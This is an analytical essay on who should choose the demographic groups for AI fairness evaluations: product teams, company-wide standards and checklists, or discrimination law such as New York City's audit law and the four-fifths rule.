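One was to start with the most severe harms. This sounds like the fairest rule, but the teams had no direct way to measure severity. Many had no process for asking the people affected, so they would have had to guess. One participant proposed multiplying the harm to a group by its share of users:

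priority = severity × share of users.

An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a fault causes harm of 2 on a ten-point scale to a group that makes up 20% of users, and harm of 9 to a group that makes up 3%. Multiplying harm by share of users gives 0.40 for the larger group and 0.27 for the smaller one, so the team deals first with a minor annoyance to many people. Ranking by severity alone would reverse the order, but then a very small group could take up the whole budget. A participant on another team asked how to balance a severe problem for a few users against a milder one for many. Product expertise does not settle that question, because the answer depends on how much weight each person's interests should have.

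Another rule was to begin with whatever was easiest, either because data already existed or because the team could quickly close the gap. Three of the seven teams discussed choosing by how easily they could fix a gap. The team working on résumé skills gave the highest priority to people who dictate their résumés, partly because it was already working with an accessibility group, and this may well have been a good choice. On a text-prediction team, someone said that poor performance for speakers of British English would be quick to fix. Madaio and colleagues doubt that these speakers get especially bad results, and society does not generally marginalise them. A quick fix may still be worth making, but a team with time for only one evaluation could spend it on people who were already fairly well served.

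Some participants ranked groups by the risk of bad publicity, asking what would go viral or how a newspaper headline would look. This can direct attention to people with a serious grievance. The scientist who wondered how poor service for British English speakers would affect the company's reputation thought that speakers of African-American language should rank higher for both publicity and harm. But ranking by publicity favours people who can attract attention on social media. Someone whom a résumé tool ranks 400th may never know that software was involved, and so have nothing to post. Concern about publicity also directs teams towards the last scandal. Participants mentioned Amazon's résumé model, a case that would prompt a team to check for bias against women but not against older applicants.

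The last rule put customers and markets first. Participants on almost every team said their companies sorted countries or languages into tiers by business opportunity. One product often started with English in the United States and Canada, then moved down the tiers. Its manager saw an ethical problem with this, because speakers of a third-tier language would receive the product two years later and, if it made people more productive, would fall further behind. The manager also worried about listening only to customers who were overwhelmingly white men in corporate America.

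The fraud-detection team was nominally choosing its own fairness measure, but in practice the decision depended on its customer, the company that ran the money-transfer platform and paid for the system. The team's fraud specialists and commercial staff had earlier disagreed over how strict the model should be, and the team had made them meet. Nobody at that meeting represented the people whose transfers the system might wrongly flag. One team member said they "gave in to the commercial point of view", and the technical manager said that the customer defined the best measure. The meeting had dealt only with overall performance, so when the workshop turned to fairness, the team could not choose a measure without consulting the parties again.

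### The limits of the trial

Madaio and colleagues recruited volunteers through direct emails and on message boards about fairness in AI. These people were probably more interested in the subject than most practitioners, so ordinary teams might do worse. But a team might think harder about its priorities if its employer required an evaluation. Six of the seven teams in the workshops made language products, which may explain why dialects and markets came up so often. The three companies remained anonymous, so readers cannot tell how typical they were.

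A more important limit is that the teams designed evaluations in the workshops but did not carry them out, so nobody measured whether the groups a team ranked low received worse service than those it ranked high. The study shows how practitioners reason when asked to choose, and gives good reason to expect mistakes, but it does not show how often they choose the wrong groups.

Its interviews and workshops also took place before 2022, and many products now use general-purpose language models that another company built. A team that buys such a model may know less about its components than the teams in this study knew about their own systems.

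### Evidence from practitioners who did not volunteer for fairness

Boufaied and colleagues avoided one of these problems by leaving the word "fairness" out of their recruitment messages. They interviewed 26 people, whose AI projects spanned 23 countries, for an average of 45 minutes each. The results were less encouraging than those from the workshops.

Sixteen of the 26 participants said that fairness did not enter into their decisions when they had to weigh it against performance, usability or deadlines. Six treated it as negotiable. They might ask for more time, or deliver the product and tell the customer that some fairness problems remained. Only four treated it as a core value, and some said they would extend a deadline to deal with it. Asked separately about missing features, 16 put the features first. One called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake". A data science manager said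 it got lower priority unless someone had explicitly made it a product requirement.

Very few participants used explicit fairness metrics. Boufaied and colleagues count three in one table and two in another. The others relied on general performance measures, made occasional checks or had no metrics. One researcher said that a model for COVID-19 data was fair if its accuracy exceeded 80%, but overall accuracy can hide very poor results for a small group. Another participant had never heard of fairness in this context before the interview.

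These answers weaken the claim that knowing a product makes someone a good judge of who is at risk. But they do not show that all 16 were neglecting people. Participants' projects included remote sensing, wireless communication and optical detection as well as banking and health care, and comparing demographic groups may have been irrelevant to some of them. Many participants were also early in their careers, and the average experience was about four and a half years. Boufaied and colleagues found no meaningful differences by role, seniority or region, but 26 interviews could have revealed only very large ones.

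A few participants did what defenders of team choice would hope for. One tested a chatbot by giving it the same query on behalf of Christians and Muslims and comparing the answers, which is a sensible test for that product. A data scientist met the finance department to agree on requirements, and one result was to exclude a feature about people's "special abilities". Excluding that feature may be less effective than it looks if proxies for it remain.

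### What experts settle for

Lack of training might explain many of these answers, but experts also compromise. For *Pragmatic Fairness*, Smith, Burke and Fiesler (2025) interviewed 21 specialists in machine-learning fairness from universities and industry. They identified three constraints on evaluation in companies: competing interests, a lack of power or access, and the need to win other people's support. These constraints led to "satisficing", the economist Herbert Simon's term for seeking a satisfactory result rather than the best one.

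Smith's dissertation defends this kind of compromise. It argues that nobody can fully achieve fairness, because people disagree about what it is and it varies with context. Practitioners still have to act with limited time and information, so they should aim for gradual improvement. Smith draws on the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, who contrasted the search for perfect justice with the gradual reduction of injustice. A résumé team that can check only sex and age this year, and leaves disability for the next, has still done something useful.

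The argument is persuasive about how much work a team should attempt, but less helpful about who should find the result satisfactory. An evaluation that only the team, its managers and its customer have to approve can satisfy all of them and still miss a large gap for older applicants. A team that compromises in this way should at least record which groups it left out, so that someone can check them later.

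### Looking for unfairness step by step

Safety engineers have long asked insiders what could go wrong. Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, adapted one of the engineers' methods to fairness and applied it to recruitment at two organisations, a European machinery manufacturer with about 2,000 employees and a school of a Swiss university with about 150.

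The method has four steps. The analysts first draw a diagram of the process, including the people, software and decisions involved. They then look through it for hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to unfair treatment. Next, they rate each hazard's impact, from none to critical, and its likelihood, from rare to systemic. A table combines the two ratings into a level of risk. For example, a hazard with high impact and systemic likelihood is a critical risk. Finally, they propose a change to the process for each hazard.

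The analysis identified 15 hazards at the manufacturer. For example, recruiters might favour candidates with familiar backgrounds, or judge the last résumés of the day differently because they were tired. At the university, the analysis identified 14 hazards, including a new one involving AI. If staff use a language model to write interview questions, candidates who practise with the same model may have an advantage.

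Looking at the whole process can reveal problems that a comparison of applicants would miss. In both organisations, for example, the choice of where to advertise might limit who heard about a job. But the lists of hazards name steps in the process, not demographic groups. A team that knows recruiters may favour familiar backgrounds still doesn't know whether to compare applicants by age, ethnicity or university.

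The two cases only partly support the idea that insiders should choose. The manufacturer's human resources director and two human resources managers at the university described their procedures and checked the researchers' written account. Two researchers then identified the hazards. The staff confirmed that the hazards were relevant and that most of the proposed changes were appropriate, but warned that local circumstances might make some changes hard to introduce. They contributed essential knowledge that a template alone could not have supplied, but the study did not test whether they would have found the same hazards on their own.

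The two researchers were trained analysts, but when they first worked separately, each missed hazards that the other found. At the manufacturer, one missed two of the 15 hazards and the other missed six. At the university, one missed three of the 14 and the other missed five. This is a good reason for a product team to have at least two people look for problems independently before they compare notes.

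The results are also some evidence against the argument that no general list can work. About half the hazards appeared at both organisations in nearly the same words, including exclusionary job descriptions, biased AI-generated recruitment text and inconsistent interviews. Others were specific to one organisation, such as the university's practice of appointing student assistants without advertising. Some of the overlap may have arisen because the same two analysts examined both organisations and knew what they had found before. Both cases also concerned recruitment, so they provide little evidence about whether one list could serve both a chatbot and a fraud detector.

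Broccia and colleagues did not test how reliable the risk ratings were, and no job applicants helped assess the hazards. It is also unknown whether the proposed changes would make hiring fairer.

### Whether more time and money would help

Defenders of team choice can reply that teams make these mistakes because they lack time, money and contact with people outside the company. Madaio and colleagues found much evidence for this. One manager had no budget for additional data and described strong pressure to release products in many places at once. Several teams' leaders wanted evidence of unequal performance before they would pay for the evaluation that would produce it. Some participants wanted their company to supply a list of groups, perhaps partly to relieve them of responsibility for the choice.

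Better resources would address some of the problems directly. A team with a budget could pay a varied group of older job seekers to submit résumés instead of borrowing its colleagues' résumés. It could also consult people who study age discrimination and keep checking groups after finishing the easy ones. If people outside the company told the team how its mistakes affected them, the team would probably estimate severity better too.

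The workshops gave teams a little of what they lacked, three hours of protected time and an expert to guide them, and the teams still used the four rules of thumb. This is weak evidence against the reply, because the teams received no money for data and met none of the people at risk. A proper test would give some teams a budget and outside advisers, give similar teams neither, and compare the groups each team chose with the groups for which its product performed worst. None of these studies did this.

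Some mistakes would also remain even with more resources. A well-funded team still has to decide how many minor harms outweigh a severe one. It still has an employer that cares about press coverage and a customer that can take its business elsewhere. The fraud-detection team had already brought the opposing sides together, and more time would not have given the people whose transfers were at stake any power over the result.

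The résumé team might face the same difficulty even if it pays for good data, compares the right age groups and finds that the tool ranks qualified older applicants too low. The employer may like the current shortlists and not want them to change, and the team depends on the employer for its income.

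## The view that the organisation should set one list

In the workshops on designing fairness evaluations, a member of a text-prediction team proposed that the company, rather than individual teams, decide which groups its products had to serve well. There was "almost like an infinite list" of characteristics to consider, the participant said, and teams "need to be told like a company-wide list". The participant wanted all the company's linguists and researchers to work on that list before the company gave it to every team.

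Madaio and colleagues heard similar requests from other participants. A manager on the same team said that the team's difficulties were not specific to its product and that it was having to work out its approach from scratch. The product also supported languages the manager had no expertise in. A central group could employ people who knew those languages and understood the harms that language can cause, and every team could use what they learned.

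A company list would also require teams to at least consider the listed groups before calling their work complete. Without a list, an engineer who wants to test the résumé-ranking tool by age must persuade colleagues to spend time on it, but if age were on the list, a colleague who wanted to skip the test would have to explain why.

### How a company standard works

Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard (version 2, released in June 2022) is a detailed public example of a company-wide rule. Suppose the developer of the résumé tool followed it.

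Before development started, the team would fill in an impact assessment and have reviewers approve it. For each intended use of the tool, the team would decide which of the three fairness goals applied and give a reason for excluding any. The goal on allocating opportunities covers employment, so it would apply here. The team would then complete the assessment's table of stakeholders, demographic groups and likely effects, ranking the groups by priority. The groups would have to include intersectional ones as well as those defined by a single characteristic. On Microsoft's form, teams must also state whether a system could affect access to employment, credit or health care, among other things. If it could, they must report the project to the company's Office of Responsible AI, which may impose further requirements.

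The later work depends on those priorities. The team checks whether its data includes enough people from the groups it has identified, and collects more where there are gaps. It sets a limit on the difference between groups, tests the system, and reconsiders the design if the difference is too large. If a difference remains, the team must record any "justifiable factors" that account for it and tell customers about the difference. The fairness goals do not forbid releasing a system that exceeds its limit. The team must review the assessment at least once a year and whenever it adds a new use.

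The Standard does not contain the company-wide list that the practitioner wanted. It requires teams to identify groups but does not name them. The closest it comes is a recommended set of best practices on age, gender identity and ancestry, which covers only North America. It also recommends, but does not require, talking to members of the groups at risk.

The guide Microsoft publishes with the form explains that the list of groups will change with the system and where people use it. It gives teams ten prompts for finding stakeholders, including end users, people the system evaluates, bystanders and people who might misuse it. Its main example is a system that predicts how long hospital patients will stay, so that staff can allocate beds. Patients from low-income backgrounds may have had short stays because they could not afford longer ones, so the system might predict short stays for such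 patients even when they are seriously ill. A fixed list of age, gender and ancestry would not have led a team to this problem, which is a good argument for leaving the groups open.

The same example shows the risk of leaving them open. According to the guide, the goal on quality of service does not apply to the hospital system, but the system may make less accurate predictions for emergency patients, partly because some have no medical history on file. If recent migrants are more likely to arrive without records, the system may work worse for them. A team could mark the goal "N/A" in good faith and be wrong. With a list that included migrants, the team would at least have had to consider whether the system worked as well for them.

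Microsoft has since rebuilt the Standard, so its current fairness requirements may differ. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) says that more than 80 employees from over 30 teams contributed to the new version. It has one chapter for developing AI and another for deploying it. Some requirements apply to every model, platform or application, while others apply only in particular cases, such as when a system acts autonomously. Employees answer a few factual questions about a product, and an internal tool directs them to the relevant requirements.

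The report also suggests why a central office might prefer to set questions and let teams answer them. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, or about ten every working day. At that rate, a central office could hardly study the users of each one closely enough to choose which groups to consider.

### Other lists and technical standards

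Lee and colleagues built CSIRO's question bank mainly from yes/no questions at three levels of detail, so that developers' answers to specific questions could inform managers' answers to general ones. Their sources included Microsoft's guide and Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire for automated decision systems, especially in public services.

Someone still has to choose questions from a long list. When the researchers tested an early version on eight AI projects, they picked three to five questions for each ethics principle and held a 90-minute interview for each project. In a later study of 28 companies, they selected and adapted five to ten questions for the interviews. An organisation could spend longer on its own products than these research interviews allowed, but few teams would answer all 245 questions carefully. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that yes/no questions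 can encourage a "checkbox mentality" and recommend asking for evidence with each answer.

International standards are also mostly about process and method. IEEE 7003-2024, a standard on algorithmic bias, covers choosing data to validate an algorithm, stating the limits within which it works, and managing users' expectations. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021), which describes ways to measure bias, and ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024), which describes ways to reduce it in systems that classify or predict. Their broader standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. A résumé developer could use these documents to organise its work, but it would still have to decide whether to compare applicants by age, because standards meant for every industry and country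 could hardly specify this.

### What practitioners wanted from a checklist

A checklist is a simpler way to give every team the same instructions. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) describes one developed with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. The researchers began with 14 interviews of 60 to 90 minutes each. Meanwhile, two of them and some colleagues drafted a checklist covering six stages of a system's life, from the first idea to changes after launch.

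Two rounds of workshops followed. In the first, 19 people suggested changes to the items and marked those that would be especially easy or difficult for their teams. The researchers then revised the checklist and drew storyboards of companies using it, some successfully and some not. In the second round, 21 people commented on the new version and the storyboards, and sketched their own ideal ways of using the checklist.

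Participants said that fairness work in their companies depended on individuals who were willing to speak up persistently. One described being "the annoying squeaky wheel". Another had watched senior employees tell a room of mostly junior designers to do the ethical thing and not worry about their careers, advice that was easier for senior people to give. A formal checklist would let someone raise a problem without seeming like a troublemaker. It would also protect fairness work when time was short, because teams first dropped work that was not part of an official process.

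Progress on accessibility gave them some reason for optimism. One participant recalled that teams used to release products despite accessibility problems but now "definitely block shipping" over them. A checklist had made it clear what a product needed, no matter who asked for the review.

The same group also saw risks in checklists. One person feared that highly procedural processes would lead to "really procedural understandings of fairness". Another remembered people who had completed security checklists and wrongly believed this made their software secure. Some worried that teams would game any fixed target, especially where managers gained from appearing to have done the right thing.

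Madaio and colleagues therefore left out numerical thresholds and specific fairness criteria. Instead, they asked teams to "scrutinize" their plans and define their own criteria. This makes the checklist harder to game, but teams can still satisfy it with a superficial answer. The résumé team could define fairness as equal selection rates for men and women, meet that definition and move on.

Experience in other fields suggests that how people use a checklist matters as much as its wording. After several airline crashes in the 1980s, researchers found that pilots had skipped or combined items that seemed redundant. Aircraft manufacturers had often written these checklists, and airlines seldom adapted them. In surgery, some surgeons at first refused to use checklists, but nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns once hospitals introduced them. This supports the hope that a checklist can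 help junior staff speak up, but it is weaker evidence about fairness itself, because an item on a surgical checklist usually has an agreed answer, while "define fairness criteria" does not.

The 2020 study is good evidence of what practitioners wanted and feared, but it did not test whether the checklist made any product fairer. The researchers left trials with product teams to future work.

### Fitting a general checklist to one product

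A follow-up study, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (Madaio, Chen and colleagues, 2024), examined how practitioners adapt the checklist. The researchers interviewed 13 practitioners from seven organisations for about an hour each. Three had already used the checklist. The researchers asked all 13 to adapt it to their own products while thinking aloud, and to draw how their teams had adapted it or would do so.

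Adapting it took substantial work. Some teams needed to add rules from their own field, such as the American law on patients' health information. Others wanted to rearrange the stages to match how they worked. One participant loved the question about whom a system would give power to or take power from, but expected colleagues to reply, "Well, what do I do about that?" Someone has to turn each question like this into tasks, assign them and decide which come first. Most participants expected a product or project manager to do this with help from data scientists. Far fewer mentioned outside experts, although one health-care practitioner wanted to involve clinicians, nurses and the person who handled billing.

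A central list might therefore save a company less effort than its supporters expect. Teams would no longer have to think of every question themselves, but they would still have to work out what each one meant for their product. It was also unclear who should do this work and who could approve it.

The work can be useful in itself. A data science manager who advised health-care clients went through an ethics checklist with the team at the start of each project. If someone later asked why a model included race or gender, which the team sometimes needed to measure whether the model affected groups differently, the team could refer back to that discussion. Madaio and colleagues suggest that adapting a checklist together can give colleagues a shared vocabulary and make them more alert to possible harms. They base this on what participants said about their own teams and did not observe teams at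 work.

An organisation can also end up reusing a list written for one product on others it doesn't suit. In the study, one team took a documentation template it had used for one dataset and modified it for another that seemed similar. The earlier version lacked sections that turned out to be highly relevant to the second dataset. A developer working with résumés would run the same risk if it borrowed Spotify's checklist for bias in music recommendations.

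### Staff who think it does not apply to them

The data science manager added the condition that the checklist was for people "engaging in good faith". All 13 participants in the 2024 study had experience of fairness work, but a company-wide rule also has to cover people who have never been interested in that work.

Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, studied such people at one technology organisation. ("RAI" stands for responsible AI.) During 2023 they observed about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions, and interviewed two members of the governance team and three data scientists. The governance team had put considerable effort into templates, step-by-step instructions and training.

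It had little effect. In the project meetings that the governance team attended, responsible AI came up only once, in passing. One data scientist skipped the fairness and validation sections of a system design template and completed only the part on data sources that she needed for her current task. A developer said she would use the assessment templates only if the organisation made her. Another team filled them in after finishing the work, to show clients that it had complied.

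These cases are a problem for the view that a requirement is enough. A requirement would make the developer submit a form, but it might be like the one the last team produced, and a form completed after the work cannot change which groups the team tested. Microsoft sensibly guards against late forms by requiring reviewers to approve an assessment before development starts, but this does not guarantee that anyone has thought hard about the answers. The 2026 report says that 99% of employees have finished the company's latest conduct training, in which responsible AI is a prominent topic, but people can finish a course without changing how they work. Microsoft's *RAI Assessment Template* warns that an assessment "cannot certify or attest to the complete safety or fairness" of a system.

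Nahar and colleagues observed only one organisation and could not record the meetings, so their account relies on notes. Staff may also have discussed fairness outside those meetings. But the findings are consistent with what practitioners in the 2020 study feared, and come from watching people at work as well as asking them.

The researchers then tried to get such staff interested. They used a language model to write short stories in which the kind of system a practitioner worked on caused serious, unexpected harm. In one, maintenance software detects that hardly anyone uses a building's accessible lift and starts delaying its repairs. The lift breaks down and traps the disabled employee who depends on it.

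In an experiment with 29 practitioners, most of whom had no special commitment to responsible AI, some read these surprising stories and others read more ordinary ones, also written by a language model. Those who read the surprising stories spent about ten times as long identifying harms and found five times as many new categories of harm. These differences in effort and breadth are large, but a longer list of possible harms may include many unlikely ones, and the participants still had to decide which mattered.

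The lift story also suggests that a list and a story can be useful in different ways. Guidance on age, gender identity and ancestry would not have brought the disabled employee to mind. A list that included disability would have, but an engineer might still not have seen how disability was relevant to a repair schedule.

### Whose categories and whose priorities

A company that operates in many countries has to decide whose categories go on its list. Guidance written in the United States might describe race in detail and leave out caste, which can matter more to a job applicant in India. Madaio and colleagues warn that pressure to expand into new markets can lead companies to treat groups as if they were the same everywhere.

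Microsoft partly avoids this problem by limiting its guidance on age, gender identity and ancestry to North America. It also recommends that teams work with user researchers to understand how groups differ from place to place. But a team releasing a product in India still gets less specific help than one in the United States, which may already know its users better.

Adding more categories would not be enough without people to act on them. Leaked documents showed that Facebook's system for detecting hate speech failed disproportionately in languages other than English, and that a lack of resources had made the problem worse. A rule that every product must work well in every language would have covered this failure, but preventing it would also have required staff who spoke those languages and data to test the system with.

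The other worry is that a company will write its list to suit its own business interests. Participants in the workshops described companies that ranked countries and languages by business opportunity. Madaio and colleagues therefore doubt that central guidance from such companies would reflect the needs of marginalised groups. A company could, for example, list only groups that are large in the markets where it sees the most opportunity.

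This is a reasonable inference, but the researchers drew it from how teams set priorities and did not examine a central list. A central office may be freer than a product team to resist a particular customer. The fraud-detection team gave in to the commercial side when it defined good performance. A company rule could have required the team to measure how often its system wrongly flagged different groups of people, whatever the customer preferred. The customer would then have had to challenge company policy, which is harder than arguing with the engineers on one project. The office is less likely to resist pressure from the executives who fund it.

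### A list to consider and rank

The participant who asked for a company-wide list acknowledged that it would be difficult to write because fairness varied with the task and the design of the product. They proposed a single list for all products, which each team would have to consider and could then rank. For example, a difference in skin colour might not affect how someone used a product, but it could still affect how well the product served them. A team could therefore give skin colour a low priority but would still have to consider it.

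For the résumé tool, the list might contain sex, age, race, disability, religion and dialect. The team would have to write something about age, so it could not check only sex and declare the tool fair. If the team planned to sell the tool in India, it could add caste. Additions like this would answer much of the objection about exported categories, provided that teams make them and don't treat the list as complete.

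The list would have to stay short because combinations of characteristics multiply quickly, and a team that had to write a paragraph on each would soon start copying old answers.

Ranking remains the weak point, because a team with a company list could still put the easiest groups first, or those that mattered most to its customers. The workshop teams had disagreed most about priorities. Written reasons would make such choices easier to notice. A team that writes "we have no data on age" has a reason to look for data, and a reviewer can challenge the claim that "age cannot affect this product". The review would work best if the reviewer did not depend on the product's sales. The central office could also compare reasons across products and, if several teams had added the same group, put that group on every team's list.

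This proposal is better than either a fixed list or a blank form because it makes omissions visible and still uses what teams know about their products. However, that judgement rests on argument, since none of these studies compared products from teams with such a list to products from similar teams without one. A large company could run that comparison by giving the list to some teams a few months before the others.

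Even a good list covers only the products of the developer that wrote it. An employer that found the developer's tests too strict could buy a résumé tool from a competitor with no list. The developer could also remove age from its list next year. Applicants over 50 would probably never hear about it, and the developer's standard would give them no right to have age restored.

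## The view that discrimination law should set the list

The main attraction of letting discrimination law decide which groups to compare is that an employer cannot choose a different law, even if it changes its software supplier. Legislatures wrote the lists of protected characteristics (those on which the law forbids discrimination in a given setting) after public argument, and courts have spent decades interpreting them. Anyone can read the lists, and a rejected applicant can sue under them. Competitors have to follow the same rules, so a developer doesn't lose customers by taking them seriously.

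Supporters of this view see no need to wait for new AI laws. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues that the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 already provides the right test for any screening device: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Burrows used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. This test is part of the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The doctrine remains in the statute, although the Trump administration opposes it. It could require the employer using the résumé tool to explain why recent qualifications matter for the job, whatever the developer's customers or managers preferred.

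### Lists that differ by country and sector

Developers have no single legal list to copy. The table compares federal employment law in the United States, the European Union's employment directives, and Article 16 of India's Constitution, which covers public employment.

| Characteristic | United States | European Union | India (Article 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, race, religion | Named | Named | Named |
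| Age | 40 and over only | Any age | Not named |
| Disability | Named | Named | Not named (a separate Act covers it) |
| Genetic information | Named | Not named | Not named |
| Caste | Not named | Not named | Named |
| Place of birth | Not named | Not named | Named |

A 28-year-old job applicant rejected for being too young may have a claim in France, but has none under US federal law. Two lists can also include the same characteristic but protect people to different degrees. American employers can defend a practice that disadvantages older workers by showing that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than the defence they need for race or sex. In *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019), a federal appeals court in Chicago held that outside applicants cannot bring disparate impact claims about age, but the judge in California's Workday case let applicants' age claims go ahead.

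The lists also vary by sector. American lenders may not discriminate against applicants for their marital status or for receiving public assistance income, and landlords generally may not refuse families with children. Federal employment law lists none of these characteristics. In the EU, the directive on racial and ethnic origin extends to housing and services, while the one on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation covers only work. A company that sold one language model for hiring, lending and customer service in all three jurisdictions would need several lists.

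Some of this variation is useful. Caste is on India's list because of India's history, which a local legislature is more likely to know than a head office abroad. Legislatures can also add to their lists, as Seattle did in 2023 when it became the first American city to ban caste discrimination. California's governor vetoed a similar state bill that year, saying that existing categories, such as ancestry, already covered caste. Whether a Californian employer should compare applicants by caste therefore depends on whether courts read those categories to include it.

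### New York City's audit law, step by step

Most discrimination law forbids an outcome and leaves employers to work out how to avoid it. New York City's Local Law 144 goes further by prescribing a test. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, it was the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial software. The city passed it in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives the details.

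An employer must first work out whether its software counts as an "automated employment decision tool". The term covers software that scores, classifies or ranks people who have applied for a particular job or are being considered for promotion, but only if the employer relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of its own staff. The law does not cover a firm that gives the software's ranking the same weight as a recruiter's opinion.

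If the law applies, the employer needs an audit less than a year old. The auditor must not have helped build, sell or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The city doesn't approve or license auditors.

The auditor then calculates results for men and women, for seven categories of race or ethnicity, and for the combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. For a tool that selects people, the measure is the impact ratio:

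impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often.

For the résumé tool, the ratio by sex is 30 ÷ 30 = 1.00, and the ratio for applicants aged 40 or over is 18.3 ÷ 35 = 0.52. Only the ratio by sex would appear in the audit, because Local Law 144 does not require comparisons by age or disability.

Some tools give every applicant a score instead of selecting anyone. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This measure can hide a gap near the top of the list. Suppose a tool scores 500 men and 500 women, and 250 from each group score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews the top 300, and 200 of those are men, women get interviews at half the rate of men.

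Finally, the employer publishes a summary on its website with the audit date, the data source, the number of applicants in each group, and the rates and ratios. The summary must also include the number of people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. Applicants who live in the city must get at least ten business days' notice that the employer uses such a tool.

The rule includes an invented audit that shows how hard the results can be to interpret. Of its 14 combined groups, only Native American women have a ratio below 0.8. The tool selected seven of the 17 women in this group, for a ratio of 0.789, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The group also makes up less than 2% of the data, and an auditor may exclude any group that small, though the summary must justify the exclusion and still report the group's size and selection rate.

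Local Law 144 does not require an employer to act on a bad audit result. The department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms this but adds that other laws prohibit discrimination. It also exempts software used to search a bank of résumés or invite people to apply, so an employer that advertised mainly to younger people, or mainly to men, would not have to audit the software that chose the audience.

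### The four-fifths rule

Readers of these audits often compare the ratios with 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. US federal agencies adopted the rule in their 1978 guidelines on selecting employees. They generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The résumé tool easily meets the threshold for sex but falls well short of it for age.

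*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) traces the rule to guidance issued in California in 1972. Watkins and Chen found no official explanation for the 80% figure. One account from the time describes a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%, made partly because the officials enforcing the guidance could not be expected to run statistical tests. For the federal agencies, the rule was a way to pick out serious cases when the EEOC faced up to 80,000 investigations a year. They later explained that it was "not intended as a legal definition".

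Software developers have turned this rule of thumb into a definition. Several popular fairness toolkits include a "disparate impact" metric, which divides one group's rate of favourable outcomes by the majority's and treats 0.8 as the boundary. Watkins and Chen argue that a practitioner who relies on this metric will misunderstand the law.

A ratio calculated from one dataset covers only a small part of what a court would consider. The claimant must first choose a suitable population for comparison. If the Brooklyn fire service hires few women, for example, the claimant must decide whether to compare its staff with the people of Brooklyn or of the whole city. The claimant then has to show a disparity, normally with a test of statistical significance, and link it to a particular practice. The employer can still defend the practice as necessary to the business, and the parties may then argue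 about whether a less discriminatory alternative exists.

The ratio and the significance test can also disagree. Suppose a large employer receives 5,000 applications from men and 5,000 from women, and its tool selects 40% of the men and 34% of the women. The ratio is 0.85, which passes the four-fifths rule, but chance would almost never produce a gap that wide in so large a pool. If a small firm selects five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.60, which fails the rule, but chance could easily explain the gap. Watkins and Chen cite a federal case that held that satisfying the four-fifths rule was not enough to defeat a claim.

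A ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate, but a higher ratio doesn't guarantee safety. The four-fifths rule was written for employment. US fair lending regulations don't mention it in connection with disparate impact, so a toolkit that applies it to loans is using a threshold from another field.

### Whether employers comply

Early evidence on Local Law 144 was discouraging. *Null Compliance* checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only about 5% of them. Nearly all of those audits showed impact ratios above 0.8. Employers with poor results may not have published them, perhaps after deciding that the law didn't cover their tools.

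The 5% figure doesn't mean the other 95% broke the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have given its output too little weight for the law to apply. An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website cannot tell whether the employer had no duty to post one or is ignoring that duty. The study's title refers to this problem.

*Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners involved in the audits, concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected the 116 published audits and judged them incomplete evaluations of bias. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), from a firm that sells compliance software, include the range of demographic groups among the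 areas where the law needs attention.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They also called the city's helpline with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the right department. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the audit found the department had received very few complaints, which the misdirected calls help explain.

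Applicants would have had trouble complaining anyway, because a law that depends on complaints works only if people know that something has gone wrong. They can see that an employer has published no audit, but not how much weight its recruiters give to a score.

The city accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. Enforcement may be getting tougher. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm's November note to clients, describes a department with more money and staff and a commissioner who has made algorithmic decisions one of several early priorities. The firm advises companies to list their hiring tools. Better enforcement would produce more audits, but they would still cover only sex, race and ethnicity.

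### What a pooled result can hide

Those audits could miss discrimination even by sex or race. The city lets an auditor combine data from several employers, even if they used the tool to fill different kinds of jobs.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for warehouse jobs, and the tool selects 40 men and 20 women. For office jobs, with the same numbers of applicants, it selects 20 men and 40 women. The impact ratio in each case is 0.50. Across both jobs, the tool selects 60 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women, so the published ratio would be 1.00.

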